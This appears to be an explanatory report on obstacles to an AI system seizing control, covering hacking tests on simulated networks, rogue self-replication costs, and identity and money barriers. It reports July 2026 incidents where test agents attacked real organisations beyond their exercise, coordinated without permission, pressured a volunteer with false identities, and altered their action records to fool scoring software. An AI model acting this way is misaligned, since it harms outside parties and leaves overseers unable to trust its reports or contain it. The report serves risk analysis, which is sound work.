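# Practical obstacles to AI systems gaining control through hacking, persuasion, institutions and robots

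## What would it mean for an AI system to gain control, and what counts as an obstacle?

An AI system gains control when it acquires enough power over people, institutions or resources that humans can no longer correct or stop it. No system has done so, and experts disagree about whether any could. A California law, Senate Bill 53, nonetheless requires developers of the most advanced models to report incidents in which they lose control of one, and the code of practice that accompanies the European Union's AI Act requires them to assess and reduce the risk.

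An AI system begins as software running on somebody else's computers. To gain control, in the sense that humans could no longer correct it, the system would need some combination of breaking into networks, persuading people, directing organisations and getting physical work done, all of which are hard. An obstacle is anything that prevents a step towards control, slows it down, makes it easier to detect or increases the resources it needs. Even an obstacle that only delays the system or helps people detect it can matter, because it may give them enough time to respond.

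The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with more than 100 contributors, traces the disagreement among experts to three questions: how capable AI systems will become, whether they will tend to use those capabilities against human intentions, and whether people will deploy them where they have the opportunity to do so. Practical obstacles are relevant to the first and third questions.

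### Control, damage and extinction

Loss of control is a wider term than gaining control. It covers any situation in which an AI system operates outside anyone's effective control, whether or not it sought this. Definitions differ on how severe the situation must be. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), written for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared the official definitions and found that the two most widely negotiated ones conflict. Under the EU code, control is lost when humans cannot reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Arguably that happens already, since a coding system recently deleted an entire production database despite instructions to change nothing. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* reserved the term for cases with "no clear path to regaining control", which excludes the database incident because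 the owners easily regained control.

Gaining control is at the demanding end of this range, and it also requires that the AI system itself take control. Bengio and colleagues call this active loss of control, as opposed to passive loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI so heavily that they gradually lose their own influence. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) credits Aguirre with another term, "control inversion", which means that the AI comes to control its controllers.

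The damage an AI system causes is a poor guide to whether it has gained control. A system could cause enormous losses and be shut down the next day. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, contrasts an AI system that resists efforts to stop it with a nuclear accident, where contamination is hard to clean up but does not work against the people cleaning it. A system could also take control and break very little. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe a future in which people remain numerous and prosperous but have permanently lost their influence over where civilisation goes. Stix and colleagues rank scenarios by severity and persistence, using economic loss as a proxy for both. On their scale, about $1.4 billion marks an event of national importance and $550 trillion is the maximum. This may suit emergency planning, but a quiet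 transfer of power would hardly register, and they leave human disempowerment out of their scope.

Gaining control is also different from causing extinction. In May 2025 Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, argued in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that it would not be easy for AI to wipe out humanity. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* replied that control comes first. It argued that a system in control could take billions of years to finish the job, and that past genocides show how little technology killing requires. The reply is right about the order of events, but its argument depends on AI gaining control, which it assumes. The order also affects which obstacles matter. Because people live scattered across the planet, it would be hard to kill everyone, but this does much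 less to prevent a system from holding power over most of them. Obstacles to extinction are obstacles to control only in scenarios where the system gains control by first killing everyone who could object.

An AI system also does not gain control when a president or chief executive uses obedient machines to seize power. That person may be beyond anyone else's control, but can still stop the machines.

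### The supposition, and what "capable" has to mean

Obstacles to gaining control matter only if a system tries to gain it, so we assume that a capable, misaligned AI system is trying. A misaligned system is one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Whether any system would try is a separate question about its goals and incentives, which we leave open.

"Trying" here means only that the system selects actions because they lead towards power. The system need not be conscious or hostile. Carlsmith sets three conditions for the kind of system at issue. First, it has advanced capability, which means it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that confer significant power today, such as scientific research, strategy, engineering or persuasion. Second, it makes and carries out plans using a model of the world. Third, it has strategic awareness, which means its model represents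 with reasonable accuracy the effects of gaining and keeping power over humans.

These conditions open an argument with six premises, all dated to 2070:

1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable.
2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but look attractive to deploy anyway.
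4. Some deployed systems do seek power, and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage.
5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith estimated the probability that all the premises hold at roughly 5 per cent in 2021 and above 10 per cent a year later, and stressed that such estimates are unstable. Whether the fifth premise holds depends on practical obstacles. Carlsmith calls the step from seeking power to getting it "non-trivial" and spends several pages on what might get in the way.

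### How an AI agent acts in the world

A trained AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Training and running a model both require compute, the field's term for specialised chips and time on them.

On its own, a language model takes in text and puts out text. Developers turn it into an agent by adding software that acts on the output. The model produces a request, such as to open a web page or run a command, and the software carries it out and feeds back the result. This cycle repeats until the task ends. What the agent can affect depends on what people have connected to it. Bengio and colleagues distinguish access, such as an internet connection, cloud computing or a channel to human users, from permissions, such as authority to execute code, open accounts or make payments. An agent that runs a firm's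 cloud computing could start up new machines, while a customer service chatbot with identical weights could not. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore treat autonomy as a property of the whole deployment rather than of the model.

A model's weights are data, so they can be copied exactly. One model can run as thousands of agents at once, each on its own task, and Carlsmith thinks these copies may share information and coordinate much better than groups of humans do. But every copy needs electricity and runs on chips that belong to someone.

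### From Bostrom's scenario to a set of stages

The dispute over obstacles goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), about machines that far exceed human thinking in virtually every domain. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, lists the six "superpowers" Bostrom thought most useful to a machine trying to take over: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and making money. An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation. In Bostrom's scenario, the takeover has four phases. Researchers build a system that becomes increasingly good at improving itself; the system takes over that work, and its intelligence explodes; it prepares in secret while appearing friendly; and it acts in the open.

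Critics say the story skips the practical steps between the third phase and the fourth. 80,000 Hours, a group that gives career advice focused on global problems, retells a version in which researchers test their system, find nothing wrong and connect it to the internet. The economy booms, and then one day everyone on Earth dies, perhaps from a weapon the system made in secret. A reader commenting on the piece called this the least convincing part of the case for AI risk, arguing that no plan in history has worked so perfectly and that a first attempt to subdue humanity would have no test data behind it.

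The literature in general gives few specifics. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios with a real causal explanation, of which only 12 described the outcome in enough detail to estimate its cost. That last count reflects detail about outcomes, so it is little evidence of whether the intermediate steps are plausible. 80,000 Hours argues that nobody in 1945 could have predicted how the nuclear danger would unfold, but it was still reasonable to worry. This justifies worrying, but judging whether a particular step would work requires someone to describe that step.

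Accounts that spell out the steps by which an AI system could gain control have much in common. The system acts outside its instructions, keeps itself running when people might switch it off or replace it, and gathers money, compute, accounts and human helpers. It turns these into power that survives discovery, and it withstands the human response. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that superintelligence would probably be fatal, describes much the same steps in *What's an example of how ASI takeover could occur?* In that scenario, the system stays covert until it is confident of winning, and meanwhile improves itself and acquires hardware.

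The order can vary. A system might gather money before anyone threatens to shut it down, or it might never leave its developer's servers because people keep giving it more authority. Still, stopping it tends to get harder as it progresses. In Carlsmith's easy case, a laboratory notices its system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down. In the hard case, the system has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world. Similarly, Sienicki and Sienicki argue that an off switch works well on a known machine but badly when the activity runs across several organisations, when hospitals or banks depend on the system staying up, or when nobody has noticed that anything is wrong.

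### Five kinds of obstacle

Carlsmith lists many things that could limit a power-seeking system, including secrecy, computing power, money, labour and the need for physical experiments. Most of the items on his list fall into five kinds of obstacle.

| Kind of obstacle | Everyday example | Example for an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Missing skill | A driver who has never flown cannot land a plane | It writes excellent code but misjudges people |
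| Missing resources | A chef with no kitchen cannot run a restaurant | It needs chips, and a factory to make them costs billions of dollars |
| Elapsed time that thinking cannot shorten | Concrete takes days to harden, whoever poured it | It has to wait for the result of a physical experiment |
| Active opposition | A bank blocks a stolen card | Security staff, police or other AI systems work to stop it |
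| Need for cooperation | A jointly owned house needs both owners' signatures | It needs people to do a job, and must pay, persuade or coerce them |

These obstacles are worth separating because greater intelligence does not reduce them all at the same rate. The next model may have a skill that the current one lacks. A system can buy or steal resources, but either leaves traces. Thinking faster does not shorten a waiting period, though a system that designs experiments well may need fewer of them and so wait less often. Opposition is the only kind of obstacle that adapts. Carlsmith points out that being good at hacking in some absolute sense counts for little if the defences of the day are better. Cooperation can fail without any hostility, for example because a supplier is busy or an official wants a form filled in.

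Secrecy reduces opposition to an AI system, because people cannot oppose what they have not noticed, but it makes the other obstacles in the table worse. Laboratories and factories are easy to notice, and a helper who must not know whom they work for is harder to direct.

### Three levels of capability

How much each obstacle matters depends on the AI system, and people who disagree about obstacles are often picturing different systems. Carlsmith warns against treating "better than human" as if it meant "arbitrarily capable", since there is a wide range of capability between the two.

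Researchers can test whether present agents lack a skill, but such findings go out of date faster than any others in this field. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that agents could not yet work on their own for as long as a loss-of-control scenario would require. Agents failed on longer tasks and lost track of their progress, and in programming they could reliably finish only some jobs that take a person about half an hour. But the length of task they could manage had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and the judgement is now dated. By December 2026 agents often completed software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

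If a system matches the top experts in every relevant trade, lack of skill mostly stops being an obstacle, but the other four kinds remain, much as they do for talented people. Carlsmith notes that a system able to beat the best individual would not necessarily beat the best human organisations with the best technology, which would include AI systems that do behave as intended. The system's advantages over any human expert are speed and numbers, so the question at this level is how far ten thousand tireless copies can make up for a lack of factories, legal standing and allies.

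Bostrom had in mind systems far beyond human experts, and almost nothing about these can be tested yet. If their superpowers exceed the rest of civilisation's abilities by definition, then opposition fails by definition too, and the remaining questions are about physical resources and time. Even the link between intelligence and power is open to doubt. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whose review *Superintelligence 8* quotes, objected that a supercomputer might compare to humans as an elephant compares to a mouse, with a much bigger brain but no control over anything.

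Carlsmith (2024), in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, suspects that much scepticism about takeover is really doubt that systems of this last sort will exist. On this reading, the classic arguments assume a machine that could take over very easily and by many different routes. If the routes are few or the odds uncertain, a rational system also has to weigh what it would lose by trying and failing, so an obstacle may deter an attempt even if it could not stop one.

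## How well can AI systems break into defended computer networks?

Hacking is the easiest of the relevant abilities to test, because researchers can build a network in a laboratory and have a model attack it. At the start of 2026, no publicly released model could take over even a small, weakly protected test network from beginning to end. By December, two models had taken over a well-secured test network in every completed attempt, without human help and typically for a few hundred dollars. But no security staff were guarding that network, and much of the remaining uncertainty is about how much difference they would make.

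### Why a break-in is harder than a single exploit

An exploit takes advantage of one flaw in one piece of software. It might get an intruder onto a single computer, with the flawed program's limited rights. The intruder then has to work out what else is on the network, gain greater rights and move through other machines to reach the ones that matter. An intruder who wants more than a quick theft also has to keep that access while the owners try to end it. Each stage depends on what the intruder learned in the last one, so the intruder has to plan, keep track of many details and recover from mistakes.

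Suppose an intrusion takes 32 steps, each with an independent 95 per cent chance of working. If any failure ends the attempt, the intruder completes the chain about 19 per cent of the time. With a second try at every step, that rises to about 92 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, because real steps are not independent and there is often more than one route. Still, a long chain is a much more serious obstacle on a monitored network, where a failed step may alert somebody who cuts the intruder off, than on an unmonitored one, where it causes only a short delay.

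### The British tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to get through on its own. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* described the first complete takeover of The Last Ones, a range that simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had offered only to selected organisations, completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

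Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system. The failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack machinery, because it got stuck among the range's ordinary computers. AISI reported that a later version of the model completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. This version had the same product name, so a test result can go out of date without a new release.

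AISI also estimates the length of the longest hacking tasks that models can complete with 80 per cent reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that faster trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

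Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range so far, has no weaknesses planted for a model to find. It simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research, and AISI spent five months building it with help from the security firm SpecterOps and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Models had to gain administrative control of the Windows computers in the research division. On 1 December 2026, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both OpenAI models had succeeded in every run they completed.

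| Simulated network | Model | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (32 steps, weak defences) | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (7 steps, industrial controls) | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (hardened, no planted weakness) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
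| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, failed every time, but models released only months later never failed. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Both models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen a model do on its ranges before. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

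Some of the conditions favoured the models. A setup error gave them more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, though they still had no login details. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that they in effect began as intruders who already had a foothold. So the test measured how well they moved around inside a network more than how well they got in. AISI had also turned off one family of Windows protections, which did not work well in the simulation, and the computers lacked the most recent security updates.

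It is harder to judge whether Zero Energy's other differences from real networks help or hinder an attacker. It is small, with no cloud services, real users or forgotten old equipment. A larger network takes longer to understand but has more openings, and some of its users will click on malicious links.

AISI ran the tests with the models' cyber safeguards disabled, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with either model. This limitation matters less for a misaligned system than for a criminal customer, because many of those safeguards train or instruct a model to refuse people who ask for help with hacking. They may not stop a system pursuing its own aims, though monitoring by the developer could still catch it.

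### What difference would defenders make?

The first ranges had no active defenders or defensive software, and a model was not penalized for actions that would set off alarms on a real network. AISI therefore concluded in April only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once somebody had given it access. Zero Energy added defensive software that runs automatically, but it still had no security team to read the alerts and respond, so a model could retry most failed steps in the chain without penalty.

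How much this matters depends on how easily defenders can detect the models and how quickly they respond. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) quotes the NCSC's assessment that such attacks would probably be detectable. The NCSC also considers it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into a proportion of British company networks, especially those that fall short of its basic standards. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so a firm that checks its alerts each morning could find that an attack had started and finished overnight.

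Some evidence suggests that models are improving faster at breaking in than at going unnoticed. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra in cooperation with OpenAI and reported the results in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The model's success rate at finding and exploiting flaws in short exercises was 100 per cent, up from 85 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its success rate at evasion was 52 per cent, against 51 per cent for the older model. GPT-6 Astra also solved 86 of 226 separate challenges using real, current software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Neither solved any in the hardest category, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

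That last finding seems to conflict with Zero Energy, which GPT-6 Astra beat every time, but the two tests used different targets. A model that cannot break into a well-made product may still get into a network where someone has set that product up badly. The security firm XBOW, which tested Mythos Preview independently, found that many weaknesses arise only from the way people configure software or from the interaction of parts that are secure individually, as The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports.

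The best experiment with live opposition used AI for both attack and defence. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) first let an AI agent attack simulated networks alone, then added other agents that tightened security, watched for intruders and responded to them. On networks of 6 and 30 computers, the attacker went from capturing every target to capturing none against the most effective arrangement of defenders. In a military intelligence exercise, it went from capturing 16 computers to none. On a simulated company network, the defender made the attacker three times slower and reduced the number of computers it captured by 45 per cent, but did not stop it.

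Detecting the attack quickly did not stop it. In the company scenario, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also tried a smaller model as the defender. It detected the intruder ten times faster than the larger model, but it failed to replace compromised login details and locked itself out of the system. The attacker took over 11 of 13 computers, the same number as with no defence.

These results suggest that active defence can turn an attacker's near-certain success into an uncertain one, but I would not put much weight on the exact figures. The study came out in April 2026, before either Astra model, and its sessions on the 6- and 30-computer networks lasted only an hour. Most of its authors work for companies that sell security AI or cyber ranges. One defensive arrangement gave an AI agent full control of every machine on the network, which many organisations would have good reason to hesitate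 to do. Nobody has yet published a test of the Astra models against a competent, alert security team.

### Two incidents in July 2026

In two separate incidents in July 2026, AI agents being tested got out onto the internet and attacked real organisations. In both, the developers' usual safeguards were off or reduced, and the agents were trying to complete hacking exercises that people had set them. The incidents are still useful evidence because the agents faced real defences.

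OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and gained complete control of at least one machine, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. They also obtained login details and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. On 19 July, agents also got into part of OpenAI's own cloud systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring sensors.

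Hugging Face was the first to notice the break-in. Its defences included AI models that sort through security alerts, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that correlating many such signals revealed the intrusion. According to the company's reconstruction, quoted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the agents had spent about two and a half days inside and left a record of some 17,600 actions. The last action the company recovered dates from 13 July.

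OpenAI took much longer to find out. On 27 June an alert led its staff to suspicious activity by the agents, but they decided that the evaluation could continue. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and that OpenAI, as a customer, asked the next day whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. According to the same article, OpenAI did not find evidence that the intruder was its own agents until 20 July.

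The second incident happened at AISI. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. A human reviewer rejected the code. AISI's investigation found no resulting harm, and no agent tried to break into AISI's own systems.

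The agents' activity began on 25 July, and AISI's security team noticed it on the 28th. Within an hour of the alert, staff had stopped every run and isolated the machines. AISI then suspended its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its evaluation work only around the start of October, as AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains. Both AISI and OpenAI took days to notice the problem. AISI contained it quickly once staff knew, but AISI owned the machines the agents were running on, which would not be true if a system had moved elsewhere.

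These events can be read as showing that the agents are alarmingly capable. METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that investigated the OpenAI case, found that 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages without permission and that about 700 of them joined the attack. One agent took the lead and assigned work to others. The agents also altered records of their own actions, mainly to fool the software that scored the exercise, and nobody had asked them to do any of this.

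The other interpretation is that security was lax. Over the summer, models from four companies reached real systems during tests. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details. OpenAI accepts that early signals could have prompted a faster response. AISI had given its agents open internet access and had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise in real time.

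I think both readings are right, but the lax-security one is less reassuring than it sounds, because a system trying to gain control would face networks as they are, including badly run ones. Two organisations that specialise in advanced AI had just shown how easily people can fail to act on warning signs. The lax-security reading does suggest that networks can be made harder to break into, since people already know how to fix most of what went wrong. AISI said that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

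The incidents are a poor guide to how a system would behave if it were hiding from human defenders, because these agents were mostly hiding from a scoring program. Hundreds of agents taking thousands of actions can search a network quickly, but each action could alert the defenders. A more careful intruder could leave fewer traces by acting less often, though it would give up some of the speed and numbers that make AI attackers formidable.

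### Finding flaws and fixing them

A model that can find a way into a network can also help the network's owners find it first. Over a month, teams from nine British government organisations used AI models to look for weaknesses in the government's own published code. They reported 407 findings, some of them critical, and spent £13,000 on model usage. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, by the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, reports that the teams fixed all the critical ones and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407. AISI ran a similar search on a copy of its research platform and found, among other problems, an error that would have let an attacker impersonate other users.

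Software makers are doing this on a much larger scale. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most of the world's servers, received fixes for more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). If this continues, software makers may close many of the holes a future AI attacker would otherwise have used.

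A fix doesn't protect a system until somebody installs it, though, and defenders lose time before that happens. The government teams found that agents reported possible flaws far faster than people could check them, and each real flaw then had to wait for repair. Owners have to test an update before installing it on a machine that patients or passengers depend on. Some equipment is so old that its maker no longer issues updates. Publishing a fix also reveals to attackers where the flaw was, so machines that miss the update become easier targets. The NCSC now wants organisations to update systems exposed to the internet within hours, and to assume that an exposed system they cannot scan, update or monitor may already have an intruder in it.

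Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that attackers and defenders use the same models, so the two sides will improve equally. Martin reports that Dave Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, doubts this because he thinks defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. If an AI agent crashes a server, an attacker loses only a few hours, while a defender suffers the outage the agent was supposed to prevent.

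For most of 2026, attacks did not rise in line with the extra flaws, but that began to change in the autumn. In November, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that the NCSC had seen a marked increase in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers were people using AI to exploit already familiar weaknesses faster and more cheaply, often with models that anyone can download. KBY Technologies reports that such models now trail the leading ones in hacking by four to six months, down from the six to ten months that AISI measured in 2025.

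Networks rely on cryptography to keep messages secret and to check that a person, a computer or an update is genuine. A serious break could therefore let an intruder skip several steps of an attack at once, on many networks, and may be harder to repair than a flaw in ordinary software. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and are withholding the methods.

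The companies say that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newest American standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. Britain's cybersecurity agency also saw no immediate threat, but it confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

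Outsiders don't know which algorithms are involved, so they cannot tell how much this weakens the obstacle. But the announcement shows that AI can find flaws in the mathematics behind a network's security as well as in its software. The newer standards already provide a remedy, but owners have to install it on an enormous number of devices. Both companies have strong reasons to hurry and plan to finish their own switch in the first half of 2027, but a factory with twenty-year-old controllers will take longer.

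### Staying in, and taking hold of equipment

Most of the tests end when the model reaches its target. To gain control of anything important, an AI system would have to keep its access while the owners changed passwords, rebuilt machines or unplugged them. Thesis9 notes that Zero Energy could not show whether a model would keep its access on a live network or do real damage there. Irregular's flat evasion scores are a reason to think that keeping access is harder than gaining it, although an intruder that copied itself widely enough might not need to stay in any one place.

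Attacks on physical equipment have another stage, because power stations, waterworks and factories use operational technology, the computers that run pumps, turbines and other machinery. Cooling Tower is the only one of AISI's published ranges that includes this stage, and one model has completed it, in 3 of 10 attempts, with nobody defending. The NCSC expects AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years and says years of underinvestment in technology have left old weaknesses exposed (*Cyber chief*, 2026).

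An AI system that attacked such a plant could stop a turbine with a few commands, but to run the plant for its own purposes, it would need fuel deliveries, spare parts and engineers who kept coming to work. Those engineers could also disconnect the network and operate some of the equipment by hand. Sabotage might still be useful to the system as a threat, but it would reveal the intrusion and give thousands of people a reason to remove the intruder.

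On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update for software that runs deep inside Windows computers. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million of them crashed. That was less than one per cent of all Windows machines, but airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals and banks lost systems they relied on. CrowdStrike had trusted access to so many important computers that a single mistake reached them all at once. An attacker who took over such a supplier would have the same access. The accident is also a good reason to test updates before installing them, but the advice to update within hours leaves little time for that.

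CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but this did not fix the machines that had already crashed. Technicians had to repair many of them one by one, often in person. By 25 July the company reported that more than 97 per cent of its Windows installations were running again. People with physical access to a computer can erase it and start again, whatever software is on it, which gives them a real advantage over an intruder that exists only on the network.

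But those technicians had no opponent, the cause was known within hours, and telephones and electricity still worked. A hostile AI system could break machines again after each repair, or damage the backup copies used to restore them. To end the attack for good, the technicians would have to cut the system off from their networks or find where it was running and shut it down.

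## Could an AI keep itself running outside its developer's control?

As long as an AI system runs on its developer's computers, the developer can stop it by switching them off. To avoid this, the system would have to copy itself to hardware its developer does not control and keep itself running there, which is called rogue replication. In laboratory tests during 2026, small models that anyone can download broke into poorly protected servers and set up working copies of themselves. Doing the same with a leading model's weights, on real networks and against people trying to remove it, would be much harder.

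### What running independently requires

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a set of risk tests from February 2026, defines self-replication as deploying a complete working replica, consisting of the model's weights, the software that turns the model into an agent, and the environment in which both run. A replica needs more than these three components to keep running for long.

| Requirement | Main obstacle |
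|---|---|
| Weights, either its own or a substitute's | Developers guard the best weights, and the ones anyone can download belong to weaker models |
| Suitable hardware | Few computers have enough of the right kind of memory |
| Money | Renting hardware costs more than agents have so far shown they can reliably earn |
| Accounts | Banks and many cloud companies check who their customers are |
| Concealment | A large model keeps expensive chips busy, which shows up in bills and usage records |
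| Repair | Software fails, passwords change, and people have to maintain the machines |

The size of a model's weights offers limited protection against copying. One model used in the replication tests has weights of about 119 gigabytes, which would take 16 minutes to send over a connection of one gigabit per second. A developer can make this much slower by limiting how fast data may leave the machines that hold the weights. Reaching those machines is harder for the system than sending the file, since an agent can use a model without having access to the file that contains it.

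A system could leave its own weights behind and install a model with publicly available weights instead. This successor would be less capable and might not share its aims. The system could also move only its surrounding software and keep sending requests to a commercial model, but the company that runs the model can close the account.

### What a thousand copies would cost

Memory largely determines how much hardware a model needs. At a common level of precision, each of the numbers in a model, called weights, takes up one byte, so a model with 122 billion weights needs roughly 122 gigabytes. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) ran a model of this size, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B from the Chinese company Alibaba, on two H100 chips. Each H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the pair can hold the model's 119 gigabytes of weights, with 41 gigabytes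 left for its working memory.

Renting the pair costs $5 to $8 an hour, so running one copy all year would cost about $44,000 to $70,000, and a thousand copies $44 million to $70 million. The largest published models have around a trillion numbers and need about 1,000 gigabytes of memory, which would fill 13 H100s. In practice, that means two servers with eight chips each. At the same price per chip, a thousand of these servers would hold 500 copies and cost $175 million to $280 million a year.

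| Model | Chips for one copy | Rent per hour | A thousand copies for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 1 A100 | $1–2 | $9–18 million |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 2 H100s | $5–8 | $44–70 million |
| Illustrative model with a trillion numbers | 16 H100s | $40–64 | $350–560 million |

These estimates are rough, because long contracts cost less than hourly rental and leading companies do not publish the size of their best models, which may be larger still. One copy can also serve many agents at once, because the chips can process several streams of text in parallel. So the roughly 700 agents that took part in the attack on Hugging Face in July did not need 700 copies of the weights.

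An ordinary botnet, a network of hijacked devices controlled remotely, has almost no such costs. In March 2026 American, German and Canadian authorities acted against four botnets that had infected more than three million devices, mostly cameras, video recorders and Wi-Fi routers, according to *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026), an explainer from the Chinese technology outlet 字母榜. The devices' owners paid for the electricity and internet connection, while the criminals running the botnets rented out access to other criminals. The Mirai botnet of 2016 infected more than 65,000 devices on its first day and passed 600,000 at its peak.

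A hacked internet-connected camera can flood a website with traffic, but it has far too little memory to run a large language model. Splitting one model across thousands of cameras would make it too slow to be useful, because the parts would have to exchange data over home internet connections for every word. An AI system could still send commands to such devices if the model itself ran on more powerful hardware elsewhere.

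### Earning money and passing identity checks

According to Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, an agent can support itself financially only if its expected income covers the cost of running the model, outside tools, cloud servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. Whoever hosts such an agent can still stop it, so the paper treats the ability to move between hosts as a separate, later stage.

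There is little evidence on income, and it is getting old. Qu and colleagues cite an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That would not cover the two H100s needed to run the 122-billion-parameter model, which cost $840 to $1,344 a week. It might just cover the single A100 that the smallest model in the table needs, at $168 to $336 a week, if there were no other expenses. In a 2025 test based on real freelance projects, one of the better agents completed only 2.5 per cent to a professional standard. Agents have improved a great deal since then, particularly at programming, so the figure would probably be higher now. But a thousand copies offering the same service would compete with each other and drive down the price.

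AI agents might earn more from crime than from legal work. *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, a 2024 analysis by METR, estimated that agents with 5 per cent of the market in one kind of email fraud would take in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. That is about what a thousand copies of the largest model in the table would cost. The fraud would also give banks, police forces and existing fraudsters a reason to look for the agents.

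An AI agent with money may still have trouble spending it, because banks have to verify their customers' identities and an AI system has no legal identity. In RepliBench, a set of tests that AISI published in 2025, models could rent computers from cloud companies but struggled with identity checks. Cryptocurrency avoids part of the problem, because whoever holds the key to a wallet controls the money in it. Qu and colleagues point to services that already sell access to AI models and cloud computing for cryptocurrency.

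Human fraudsters get past identity checks often enough that the checks are unlikely to stop a capable system every time. The checks still add expense or effort to each account, and they leave records that investigators can use to find related accounts. A person who let the system use their name would remove much of the difficulty, but might also reveal what it was doing.

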